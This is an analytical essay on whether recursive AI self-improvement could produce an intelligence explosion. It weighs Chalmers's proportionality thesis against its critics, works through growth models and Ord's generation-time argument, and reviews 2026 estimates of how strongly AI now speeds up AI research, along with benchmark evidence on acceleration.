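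Walsh anticipates this kind of reply and says it assumes what it should prove, that people are clever enough to build the machine that starts the chain. He is right that this is an assumption. Chalmers lists its failure as a possible obstacle and gives only preliminary reasons to doubt that it will fail. But Walsh doesn't show that the assumption is false, and he says himself that some level of intelligence might be a tipping point. In *The Singularity May Be Near*, Roman Yampolskiy (2017) examined all six of Walsh's arguments and reached similar conclusions, except that he thought a singularity more likely than not.

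### The assumption that carries the argument

The step to superintelligence depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves. If the thesis is true, that machine can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on. These gains compound, so the machines reach 2.6 times human intelligence after ten generations and pass 100 times after 49. Suppose instead that each gain is half the previous one (10%, then 5%, then 2.5%). The machines could then go on improving forever and never get more than about 21% above human level.

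Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one family of AI systems, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains reaches a limit. Chalmers answered in *The Singularity: A Reply* that his definitions already require each generation to beat the last by some fixed minimum. That answers the logical objection, but it leaves open whether anyone could build a next generation that meets the definition. Chalmers accepts this. He wrote that the prospects for a full singularity may depend largely on the proportionality thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had focused on it.

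His evidence for the thesis is weak. He points out that Alan Turing differed only slightly from an average person in design ability, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad makes two objections, and both seem right. The example comes from the first years of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries, so it can't show that large returns would continue through many rounds of improvement. The example also depends on equating intelligence with design ability, but some of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was and couldn't have designed a computer. It also isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything themselves, as the next step in the argument requires.

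A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences illustrated the weakness with a parody. If we could train a superteacher, better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, that person could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects that to happen. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and that the capacity of the human brain would eventually limit the gains. Machines may not have the brain's limits, but that doesn't show that their gains would be proportionate.

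Bostrom tried to supply better evidence in *Superintelligence* (2014). He supposed that AI systems had been doubling in capacity every eighteen months with roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If so, AI becomes easier to improve as it gets better. But Thorstad cites economists who found that the chip industry's research productivity fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. The industry kept Moore's law going only by devoting far more people and money to it, which is evidence that chips became harder to improve.

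Thorstad, however, argues only against very fast growth. He says that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is slower than what people often mean by an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's conclusion requires only that superintelligence arrive within decades of AI passing human level, so twenty years would be soon enough. Someone could therefore accept most of what Thorstad says about speed and still accept Chalmers's conclusion.

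### Harder ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and the rest are harder to catch. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty drugs approved by the American regulator. By the 2000s, the same amount produced fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems rather than the people working on them.

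More effort can make up for harder problems, as it did in the chip industry. In an intelligence explosion, the AI systems supply the effort, and better systems supply more of it. In the model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), ideas get harder to find, and an explosion follows only if the returns from better AI outweigh that difficulty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly concludes that the explosion Good predicted may not follow if returns diminish or a bottleneck slows self-improvement. Thorstad's figures are therefore good evidence against Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but they don't show that one is impossible.

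He argues that the parts of a process that can't be sped up limit how fast the whole can become. If a tenth of the time in AI research goes on experiments that nobody can hurry, even infinitely fast researchers would make the work only ten times faster. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes sceptics who make much the same point about computing power. They argue that researchers eventually have to test ideas in large experiments, so extra researchers are of little use without extra chips.

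Thorstad goes too far when he concludes that a single bottleneck would be enough to "halt" an intelligence explosion. His arithmetic shows only that a bottleneck would limit the speed-up, and even a tenfold speed-up might be too fast to predict or control. The limit isn't necessarily permanent either, because researchers might find a way to do without the slow experiments. The next slowest part of the process would then limit the speed-up, so his argument is a good reason to expect uneven progress.

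Physical limits are the most certain obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but perhaps the least informative. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing more together makes circuits overheat, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. Chalmers agrees that physics rules out infinite growth, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to the upper limit of intelligence. Walsh replies that there is equally little reason to think the limit lies far beyond us. Neither has any evidence about where the limit is, so they could both be right. The existence of a limit rules out infinite growth, but it doesn't rule out superintelligence unless the limit is low.

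Walsh argues from computational complexity for a different kind of limit. For some problems, each added item doubles the number of steps needed in the worst case. Doubling a computer's power then lets it handle just one more item, so even exponential growth in power brings only steady progress. Other problems are undecidable, so no amount of computing power could solve every case. But as Walsh admits, AI mostly uses rules of thumb that work well enough without solving the worst case. The same barriers apply to people, and a machine could far exceed us without overcoming them. Chalmers made a similar reply to the logician Selmer Bringsjord, arguing that, as far as anyone has shown, mice, apes and Einstein all lie within the limits of ordinary computation, so those limits allow large differences in intelligence.

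Thorstad has some evidence that exponential growth in computing power usually brings only steady progress. In a survey he cites, it brought linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reserves. How far this counts against an intelligence explosion depends on the scale used to measure progress. Chess and Go ratings use the Elo system, in which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. A steady rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. This point doesn't obviously apply to weather forecasts, but it shows that the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Both Walsh and Chalmers concede that the claim about explosive growth in intelligence depends on how people measure intelligence.

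### A speed explosion is not an intelligence explosion

A singularity could also happen without machines becoming any cleverer, by a route Yudkowsky described in 1996, following the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and human-level AIs take over the research, the first doubling takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the one after that three months. These periods add up to four years, at which point speed would be infinite.

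In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), Marcus Hutter argues that a speed explosion need not be an intelligence explosion. He imagines a society of intelligent programs living in a simulated world. If their computers speed up everything in that world equally, the inhabitants notice no change, except that the world outside seems to slow down. People outside see the activity speed up until it is too fast to follow and looks like noise. Neither group observes an increase in intelligence.

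Speed helps in some games more than in others. Tic-tac-toe has a perfect strategy that is easy to learn, so a faster player can't play any better. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but nobody can calculate it, so faster computers can keep getting closer to it. Hutter doesn't know which game the real world resembles more. He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and on his formal measure it has a maximum that no real computer can reach. He doubts that people are already near that maximum, though he can't rule it out.

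Walsh makes the point more bluntly, adapting an example from Vinge, when he says that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This is a good argument against expecting faster chips alone to produce human-level AI. It is much less convincing once human-level AI exists, because a researcher with a thousand times as long to think will usually make more progress. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. People would have great difficulty predicting or controlling such a being, whether or not we call it more intelligent.

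The speed explosion has a more serious weakness, because thinking isn't the only work that takes time. As Hutter says, machines in factories still have to build the faster computers. If this takes three months per generation, however fast the designers think, the generation time would fall towards three months instead of zero. Speed would still eventually grow about sixteenfold a year, but it would never become infinite.

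### Replacing "intelligence" with the ability to do AI research

In the argument so far, intelligence is a single quantity that people and machines have in different amounts. Riemer and Peter reject this in their University of Sydney article, arguing that human intelligence is inseparable from having a living body with needs and from learning continuously by acting in the world. A language model has no body or needs, yet it outperforms nearly everyone at drafting a contract. They say that the question of whether the person or the model is more intelligent "does not compute".

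Chalmers anticipated this objection. He showed that the argument works with any ability for which an increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems that have it. His example was programming. The ability to do AI research is an even better candidate. The conclusion is then that AI will match human AI researchers, then surpass the best of them, then become far better than any of them.

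This version doesn't depend on there being a single scale of intelligence, because a machine could be hopeless at tasks any child can do and still be an excellent AI researcher. It also answers Walsh's complaint that doing a task is different from improving at it, because here the task is improving AI. It avoids part of Thorstad's criticism too, since nobody has to infer design ability from general intelligence.

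AI research itself requires several abilities, such as writing code, running experiments and judging which questions are worth asking. If machines excelled at the first two but not the third, human judgement would be the bottleneck. Riemer and Peter's objection therefore still applies in a narrower form, though it now concerns a job whose results people can inspect.

The other drawback is that the conclusion is no longer about superintelligence. A machine that far exceeded people at AI research might be no better than they are at diplomacy or biology. Chalmers therefore needs a further premise, that growth in the self-amplifying ability brings growth in other abilities that people care about. He points out that the link can be indirect, since the research machine needn't understand biology if it can build another machine that does. This is plausible where designers can easily tell good work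 from bad, and less so for something like wisdom. Chalmers regards the strength of these links as an open question.

Replacing "intelligence" makes the proportionality thesis easier to test, but provides no evidence that a better AI researcher can build a proportionately better successor.

### Which premises measurement can reach

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers, in a talk presenting the argument, had refused to define his three levels of AI. The published paper defines them, but only by comparison with people and mice, so some disagreements about the premises are about what the terms mean.

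| Step in the argument | What measurement could show | What depends on a definition |
|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI | Whether AI matches people on a chosen set of tasks | Which tasks count, and how well AI must do on the worst of them |
| AI beyond human level | Whether more training, data or better algorithms still bring gains | Whether AI must surpass the best person at everything or only at research |
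| Proportionate gains | How much better each system makes its successor | The scale on which people measure "better" |
| Superintelligence | Whether gains in AI research carry over to other fields | How far beyond people is far enough |

Proportionality is the most useful of these to measure because the argument depends on it most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* frames it as the practical question of how much more capable the next generation of models becomes when one generation improves by one unit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* accepts that the level of AI technology has no natural unit, but compares the returns from better AI with the rate at which research gets harder. Rescaling changes both by the same factor, so the choice of unit doesn't affect their ratio. Thorstad's warning about Turing still applies because the thesis has to hold for many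 systems that people haven't built yet, and measurements cover only existing ones.

The phrase "absent defeaters" is different because it depends on what people choose to do. Chalmers counts some resource shortages as defeaters, so a lack of energy or money could prevent superintelligence without making his conclusion false. But he thinks the most likely defeater is a lack of motivation or a deliberate decision to prevent the next step. When he discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try to stop such research, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to succeed first.

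## Growth models and the limits of short-run measurement

Chalmers's argument depends on each AI system being able to build a proportionately better successor. Economists and computer scientists have turned that assumption into an equation, so that they can ask how fast AI would improve and whether the process would run away. In the standard version, A is some measure of AI capability, and it grows at the rate

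dA/dt = kA^r

The number k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r determines how the pace changes as AI gets better. When r is 1, doubling AI's capability doubles the speed of further progress, so capability grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. When r is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the speed, so growth is slower than exponential. Better AI still speeds up progress as long as r is above 0. When r is above 1, growth is singular, which means that each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

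### A worked example

In this equation each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before it. Suppose that the first takes a year. The next five then take the following times, in months:

| Doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 13.8 | 12 | 10.4 |
| Third | 15.8 | 12 | 9.1 |
| Fourth | 18.2 | 12 | 7.9 |
| Fifth | 20.9 | 12 | 6.9 |
| Sixth | 24 | 12 | 6 |

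At r = 1.2, the sixth doubling takes half a year, and infinitely many doublings would take about 7.7 years in total. At r = 0.8, the sixth doubling takes two years, and the total time grows without limit as the doublings continue.

The three cases end very differently, but at first they look almost the same. After two years, capability has reached 3.7 times its starting level at r = 0.8, 4 times at r = 1 and 4.5 times at r = 1.2. If the tests could be wrong by 15% in either direction, a measured value of 4 would fit all three. After five years the figures are 16, 32 and 183, which are easy to tell apart, but by then the curve for r = 1.2 is less than three years from going vertical.

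Real data are harder to interpret than this because developers have kept adding chips, money and staff. The exponent describes only the growth that comes from better AI, so an analyst has to subtract all other growth first, and each subtraction adds error.

### Another quantity called r

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use r differently in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their r is the number of times software doubles when research effort doubles. They estimate it by dividing the rate at which AI software has been improving by the rate at which research effort has been growing, using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort. They conclude that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown, which puts r above 1.

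The ratio and the growth exponent are easy to confuse because both have their threshold at 1. The economist Charles Jones's 1995 model shows how they are related. In it, progress is proportional to L^λ × A^(1−β), where L is the number of researchers, λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If AI systems do all the research, doubling the efficiency of their software (A) lets the same chips run twice as many of them, so L grows in proportion to A. The growth exponent is then 1 + λ − β, while Eth and Davidson's ratio is λ ÷ β.

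If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, for example, the ratio is 1.2 but the growth exponent is only 1.1. With a first doubling of one year, the curve would reach infinity after about 15 years. Someone who mistook the ratio for the exponent would expect this after 7.7 years.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the equation with A^r, any growth that is faster than exponential reaches infinity at a finite date. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this comes from the choice of equation and isn't true of explosive growth in general.

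His main counterexample is growth at the rate A log A. The logarithm of capability then grows exponentially, so capability squares at regular intervals, for example from 10 to 100, then to 10,000, then to 100 million. This eventually overtakes every exponential. But the doubling times shrink roughly in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and because the sum of that series has no limit, capability is finite on every date.

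Ord suggests how such growth could arise. If there are A AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, in proportion to log A, then the total rate of progress is proportional to A log A. Ord later discovered that Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the technological singularity, had preferred the same formula in 2003, arguing that infinite knowledge is hard to explain in a finite world. Kurzweil therefore didn't expect growth to reach infinity in a finite time.

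A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) considers a more pessimistic assumption. If designing machines is like playing chess, where extra computing power helps less and less, the rate of progress might be proportional only to log A. Capability would then grow like T log T over time T, barely faster than a straight line. In all of these equations, better AI improves itself faster, so that assumption alone is consistent with anything from nearly steady progress to a vertical curve.

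### Generation time

The equations so far treat self-improvement as continuous, but in practice AI improves in rounds. A laboratory trains a model, uses it to help design the next one, and then has to train that one. Ord calls the length of one round the generation time, a term he borrows from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

Singular growth is much harder to achieve if improvement comes in separate rounds. Suppose that each round takes a year and that capability starts at 2 and squares itself each time. After ten years it is a number with 309 digits, but it is still finite, because there have been only ten rounds and each added a finite amount. If the time per round is fixed, capability cannot become infinite by any particular date, however large the gains per round.

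Capability can reach infinity only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Ord proves that singular growth then requires exactly two things:

- The generation times must add up to a finite total. They do if each round takes half as long as the last, since 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on comes to 1. They don't if the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on.
- Capability must grow without limit over the rounds, though it may grow very slowly.

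Greatly exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. A process with very large gains per round never reaches infinity if its rounds shorten slightly too slowly, but it can get there even with gains that shrink every round if the rounds shorten fast enough.

The speed explosion that Solomonoff and Yudkowsky described meets both conditions in theory, but the time needed to manufacture faster chips holds it back. Ord thinks every important loop has a similar minimum time. Designing a successor to today's chip-printing machines takes decades, and designing a better way to train models takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but he expects the gains to run out quickly unless the underlying model also improves.

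He therefore finds it more plausible that progress starts out exponential, at the pace of human research. As AI takes over the work, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, growth settles into a new, much steeper exponential if each round still improves capability by the same percentage. Finally, capability levels off near a ceiling. The ceiling could be far above human level or, if the data or the starting design were poor, not very far above it.

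Forecasters quote doubling times more often than generation times, but doubling times can mislead about whether growth is singular. Suppose that each round of improvement takes six months, and that successive rounds multiply capability by 2, then 4, then 16. The doubling time falls from six months to three and then to six weeks, and it will keep falling towards zero. But growth can't be singular, because the generation time is always six months. Ord suggests that governments might require leading laboratories to report their generation times.

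### What a finite record can show

Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. In the standard equation, rising growth rates mean that r is above 1 and that the measure will reach infinity in a finite time. But Ord points out that if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability would grow faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity.

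More data of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter. Whether growth is singular depends on the whole future relationship between capability and the speed of progress, and any record covers only part of it. A process could weaken or strengthen later, however it looks now. So nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from a finite stretch of data without assuming the form of the curve. Noise in AI measurements makes the judgment even harder near the threshold.

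*Iron Makes Iron* reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in October 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. This speedup could be the start of growth toward a singularity or a one-time shift to faster exponential growth.

Ord still finds some measurements informative. He counts it as evidence for an explosion if a given percentage gain in capability produces a larger percentage gain in the speed of progress, and as evidence against one if it produces a smaller gain. He also recommends watching how that relationship changes and how far generation times can fall. His result most undermines forecasts that date the singularity by fitting a curve to a few years of scores. It matters less to a government that wants to know how capable AI will be in three years, because curves with very different long-run behavior can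 give similar forecasts over that period.

### How a score could become infinite

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR publishes the best-known series of time horizons, which have grown at least exponentially in recent years. Ord argues that a time horizon could go to infinity without a singularity.

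He compares the time horizon to a standard measure in engineering, the average time a machine runs before it fails. Suppose a system fails once in a hundred tasks, then once in a thousand, and then never. The average number of tasks between failures has become infinite, but the system's reliability has only risen from 99% to 99.9% to 100%. Perfect reliability at a certain kind of task is impressive but not paradoxical. In the same way, an infinite time horizon would mean only that an AI system could do the sort of computer work in METR's tests without error, however long the task. It might still be unable to learn from experience or from a few examples, and it might not be creative. Other systems might be able to solve much harder problems of the same type.

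The current tests couldn't show an infinite horizon because their longest tasks are 16 hours. Ord's objection would still apply to tests without that limit.

People who disagree about whether to use a score or its logarithm can still agree about whether growth is singular, because if the score goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. People can't agree in this way if one measure has a maximum and the other doesn't, or if one covers a narrow field and the other a broad one. Ord mentions computing efficiency as a narrow measure. Even with unlimited computing power, today's methods might not produce a system that excels at work where the answers can't be checked automatically.

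### Danger without singular growth

Ord warns readers not to take comfort from the difficulty of achieving singular growth. He thinks many of the dangers would already arise if AI research simply ran ten times faster than it would with people alone.

His reason is that AI safety research, deliberation inside the companies and society's ability to respond might not speed up with it. Each new model would also be a bigger jump from the last, leaving less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. A company a few months ahead of its rivals would have a much larger lead in capability. All of this could happen without the curve going vertical or even bending upwards.

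Whether growth will be singular therefore has little practical importance. The more important question is whether better AI is speeding up AI research enough to keep progress accelerating, which several researchers have tried to estimate.

### How strong the loop is now

The most explicit calculation is in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors published in September 2026. They ask whether AI progress would accelerate even if the number of researchers and computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. This acceleration need not continue to infinity, because a bottleneck could stop it.

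In their model, the strength of the loop is three numbers multiplied together, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1.

The first number is the return to research, which Eth and Davidson also use. It is the ratio of software growth to growth in research effort. Cunningham and his co-authors assume that the efficiency of AI algorithms tripled each year, meaning that each year developers needed a third as much computing power to reach the same level. They assume that research effort also tripled each year, so the ratio is 1.

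The second is how much AI capability rises when algorithms become more efficient. They put this at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks.

The third is how much research effort rises with each extra ECI point. They had almost no direct evidence for this, so they calculated how large it would need to be. For the product to reach 1, a one-point gain would have to make research about 15% more productive. They then compared that with what seems to have happened. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI sped up engineering. In 2026 Anthropic's engineers estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point,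 so on these figures the loop has a little over half the strength it needs.

The calculation is transparent, which makes it easy to see how fragile the answer is. Cunningham and his co-authors think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, and a METR survey of technical workers in early 2026 found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. On the other hand, one estimate they list puts the improvement in algorithms at tenfold a year instead of threefold, once every stage of training counts. Putting these figures into the same formula, with nothing else changed, gives very different strengths:

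| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Loop strength (above 1 is self-sustaining) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.4 times | 0.14 |
| 3 times | 2 times | 0.28 |
| 3 times | 4 times | 0.56 |
| 10 times | 2 times | 0.59 |
| 10 times | 4 times | 1.18 |

The highest figure is more than eight times the lowest and is above the threshold. It combines the most generous choice for each input, so it isn't a good reason to think that self-sustaining acceleration has begun. But the published estimates don't rule out that possibility as firmly as "9% against 15%" might suggest.

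The loop is probably also getting stronger. Cunningham and his co-authors note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points may therefore understate the effect of the latest point.

### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published the same month, is more sceptical. Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. On a scale where 1 is enough for the loop to sustain itself, this puts its current strength at 0.1 to 0.2, close to the bottom of the range in the table.

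Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, since it makes researchers and engineers more productive and powerful models train and improve smaller ones. He also expects AI to improve itself autonomously at some point, and to become superhuman in fields such as formal mathematics, where software can generate endless problems and check the answers. He doubts that any of this will lead to a runaway without a major conceptual breakthrough.

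His main reason, like Thorstad's, is diminishing returns. He expects each gain in capability to speed up research less than the one before, and sustained acceleration to require exponentially more computing power and money. He adds that AI progress shows no acceleration yet, although METR's finding about Anthropic came out after he wrote.

He also argues that AI is further from doing research alone than the usual benchmarks suggest. OpenAI reports that its models, working without human help on real research tasks inside the company, succeeded 86% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the rest. In METR's tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had the same 80% success rate on three-hour tasks. Extrapolating from ECI scores, Naam expects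 the equivalent task length for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to be about four hours, 16 times what OpenAI found in its own research.

The gap matters because autonomous research requires completing many tasks in sequence. A system that succeeds at each task 86% of the time will complete ten in a row only 22% of the time, if failures are independent and nobody corrects them. Naam cites similar evidence from Anthropic. The company's models collaborate on or lead more than 90% of its research tasks, but none of those tasks counts as fully autonomous.

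This is good evidence that AI can't yet run a laboratory, but weaker evidence about the strength of the loop, because AI can speed up research without working alone. A model that needs correcting every 15 minutes could still double a researcher's output. Naam concedes that OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's. The flat trend at OpenAI may also hide some progress if researchers give better models harder tasks of the same length.

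He says he could be wrong, since forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Even if his figure is right, the wait may be short. If, for the sake of argument, the loop's strength doubled every year, a loop 5 to 10 times too weak would become self-sustaining in two to three and a half years. With the fourfold estimate from Anthropic's engineers, it would take less than a year. The rate at which the loop is strengthening therefore matters as much as its current strength, and nobody has measured that rate well.

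The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely, based on research spending. According to Noah Smith's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), they find that AI progress has sped up but that each unit of it has cost more than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This makes an explosion less likely, but growth in Jones's model is still explosive if λ is larger than β.

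### What changes if AI does all the research

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent it if task automation advances fast enough.

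Davidson and his co-authors' result contradicts Naam's and Cunningham's less directly than it seems to. They assume that AI has taken over software research completely, whereas Cunningham and his co-authors estimate the loop as it is now, when people still do much of the work.

The calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives some idea of how much that assumption matters. On one rough estimate, improving an AI researcher by one ECI point is worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of the old one. The benefit to research as a whole depends on the share of the research budget spent on running AI systems. For the loop to sustain itself, that share would have to be somewhere between about half and all of the budget. No laboratory publishes the figure, but OpenAI has reported that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding grew a hundredfold in six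 months.

Davidson and his co-authors also include more feedback loops. *Will AI transform economic growth?*, a podcast about their research, lists software, hardware and general technological progress, each of which speeds up the others. Better AI also raises economic output, which pays for more research. Together, these loops can sustain themselves even if each is too weak to do so alone. In Cunningham and his co-authors' simplified version, the strengths of the loops add up, so loops with strengths of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2 would together pass the threshold of 1. But the loops through the economy are slower, because people have to earn the money, build the factories and install the chips.

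Ord's argument about generation time also applies to this simulation. Growth models of this type are continuous, so in effect they let the time for each round shrink to zero. The result is best read as a forecast of very fast growth within six years, which would slow once a round of the loop cannot get any shorter.

### Whether a million copies make a million researchers

Many of these models also represent an improvement in AI software as an increase in the number of AI researchers. Ord observes that this makes them models of a labour explosion, since the researchers needn't get any cleverer. Their results then depend on how useful the extra researchers are.

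Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* questions the standard models' assumption that doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress up by the same proportion, whether the number goes from ten to twenty or from a billion to two billion. This is implausible because a project can use more people only if it divides into tasks that they can do at the same time and then combine. The piece nevertheless concludes that automating research would probably produce a technological explosion.

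In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Ramez Naam takes the same objection further. In the experiments he reviews, running many AI agents in parallel solves problems faster, but the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop. If that trend held for a billion agents, the gains would be orders of magnitude smaller than in the models that predict an intelligence explosion. He admits that there are fewer experiments than he would like, and a trend from small groups of agents may not hold for a billion. His evidence is still better than the usual assumption, which isn't based on any experiments with AI agents.

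*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. Several well-known researchers have remarked that such agents contribute to frontier research but pick only the low-hanging fruit. If so, the first months of automated research would make the loop look stronger than it is, because the agents would find the easy improvements quickly and then run out of them.

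Laboratories could test much of this themselves. Cunningham and his co-authors suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of AI labour and computing power, then comparing their progress. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

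## Whether AI progress has sped up and whether AI is the cause

If better AI is already speeding up AI research, progress should be faster than it was a few years ago, and the extra speed should come from AI rather than from more chips, more staff or a lucky discovery. Most public evidence is about the pace of progress, and until November 2026 hardly anyone outside AI companies had seen data that could show the cause.

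### Eight curves and four measures

The most careful public test for acceleration is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), which uses four measures of AI ability. The first is the ECI. The second is the logarithm of METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate, which turns steady exponential growth into a straight line. The third is an index built from several sets of mathematics problems, and the fourth is an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code for unusual tasks.

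The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, which means that the pace never changed. Another was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for all the others. Reasoning models, which first appeared in 2024, write out a long stretch of working before they answer. The other six were a line with at most one bend, four curves that steepen gradually, and a hyperbola, which represents singular growth.

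A flexible curve can fit almost any past record, so Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted data they hadn't been fitted to. For the ECI, the researchers fitted each curve to the scores up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with later scores. They then added the next data point and repeated this until they ran out of data. The main measure of a curve was its average error over the six months after each fit.

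Progress had clearly sped up since 2023 on three of the four measures. Overall, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. A single straight line best predicted the fourth measure, WeirdML V2, so it showed no acceleration.

The pair of lines doesn't support the claim that a singularity is in progress. A new method would produce a jump onto a steeper straight line, whether or not AI helped to find the method. In a runaway, the line should keep getting steeper. But the test doesn't rule out a runaway. On any one measure, several of the steepening curves fit nearly as well, and Ord showed that no finite record can settle the long-run shape.

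Epoch AI is also cautious about attributing the acceleration to "reasoning". Within a few months, developers began to spend more computing power on each answer and to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and software rewards the attempts that succeed. Either change could have caused the acceleration. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis from early 2026, predicts that the pace will fall back in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of spending on computing power. The pace would probably fall because a company can increase a small budget tenfold in a year but can't keep doing so once the budget is large.

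WeirdML V2 may be different because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers haven't concentrated on training models for such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. The three measures that showed faster progress mostly test programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. Progress has accelerated for that kind of work, but whether it has also accelerated for work that is hard to check, such as management, is an open question.

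### Why the newest models are hard to measure

Since that study, the best public ECI scores have stayed close to the faster trend. Epoch AI's figures from September 2026 show the top score rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and its GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later, a rate of about 16 points a year. So the best public models are improving quickly, but the index shows no second acceleration comparable to the one that reasoning models brought.

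METR's time horizons used to show the fastest growth of any well-known measure. METR previously estimated that they doubled every seven months, or roughly tripled each year. After METR revised its tests in January 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months.

But the tests have now become too easy for the best models. To measure a model's ability, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks, so its ability was difficult to measure. The newsletter concluded that the apparent acceleration of those months could be a statistical artefact. In May, METR gave a later Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and called measurements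 above that length unreliable. Until METR adds longer tasks, time horizons can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down during 2026.

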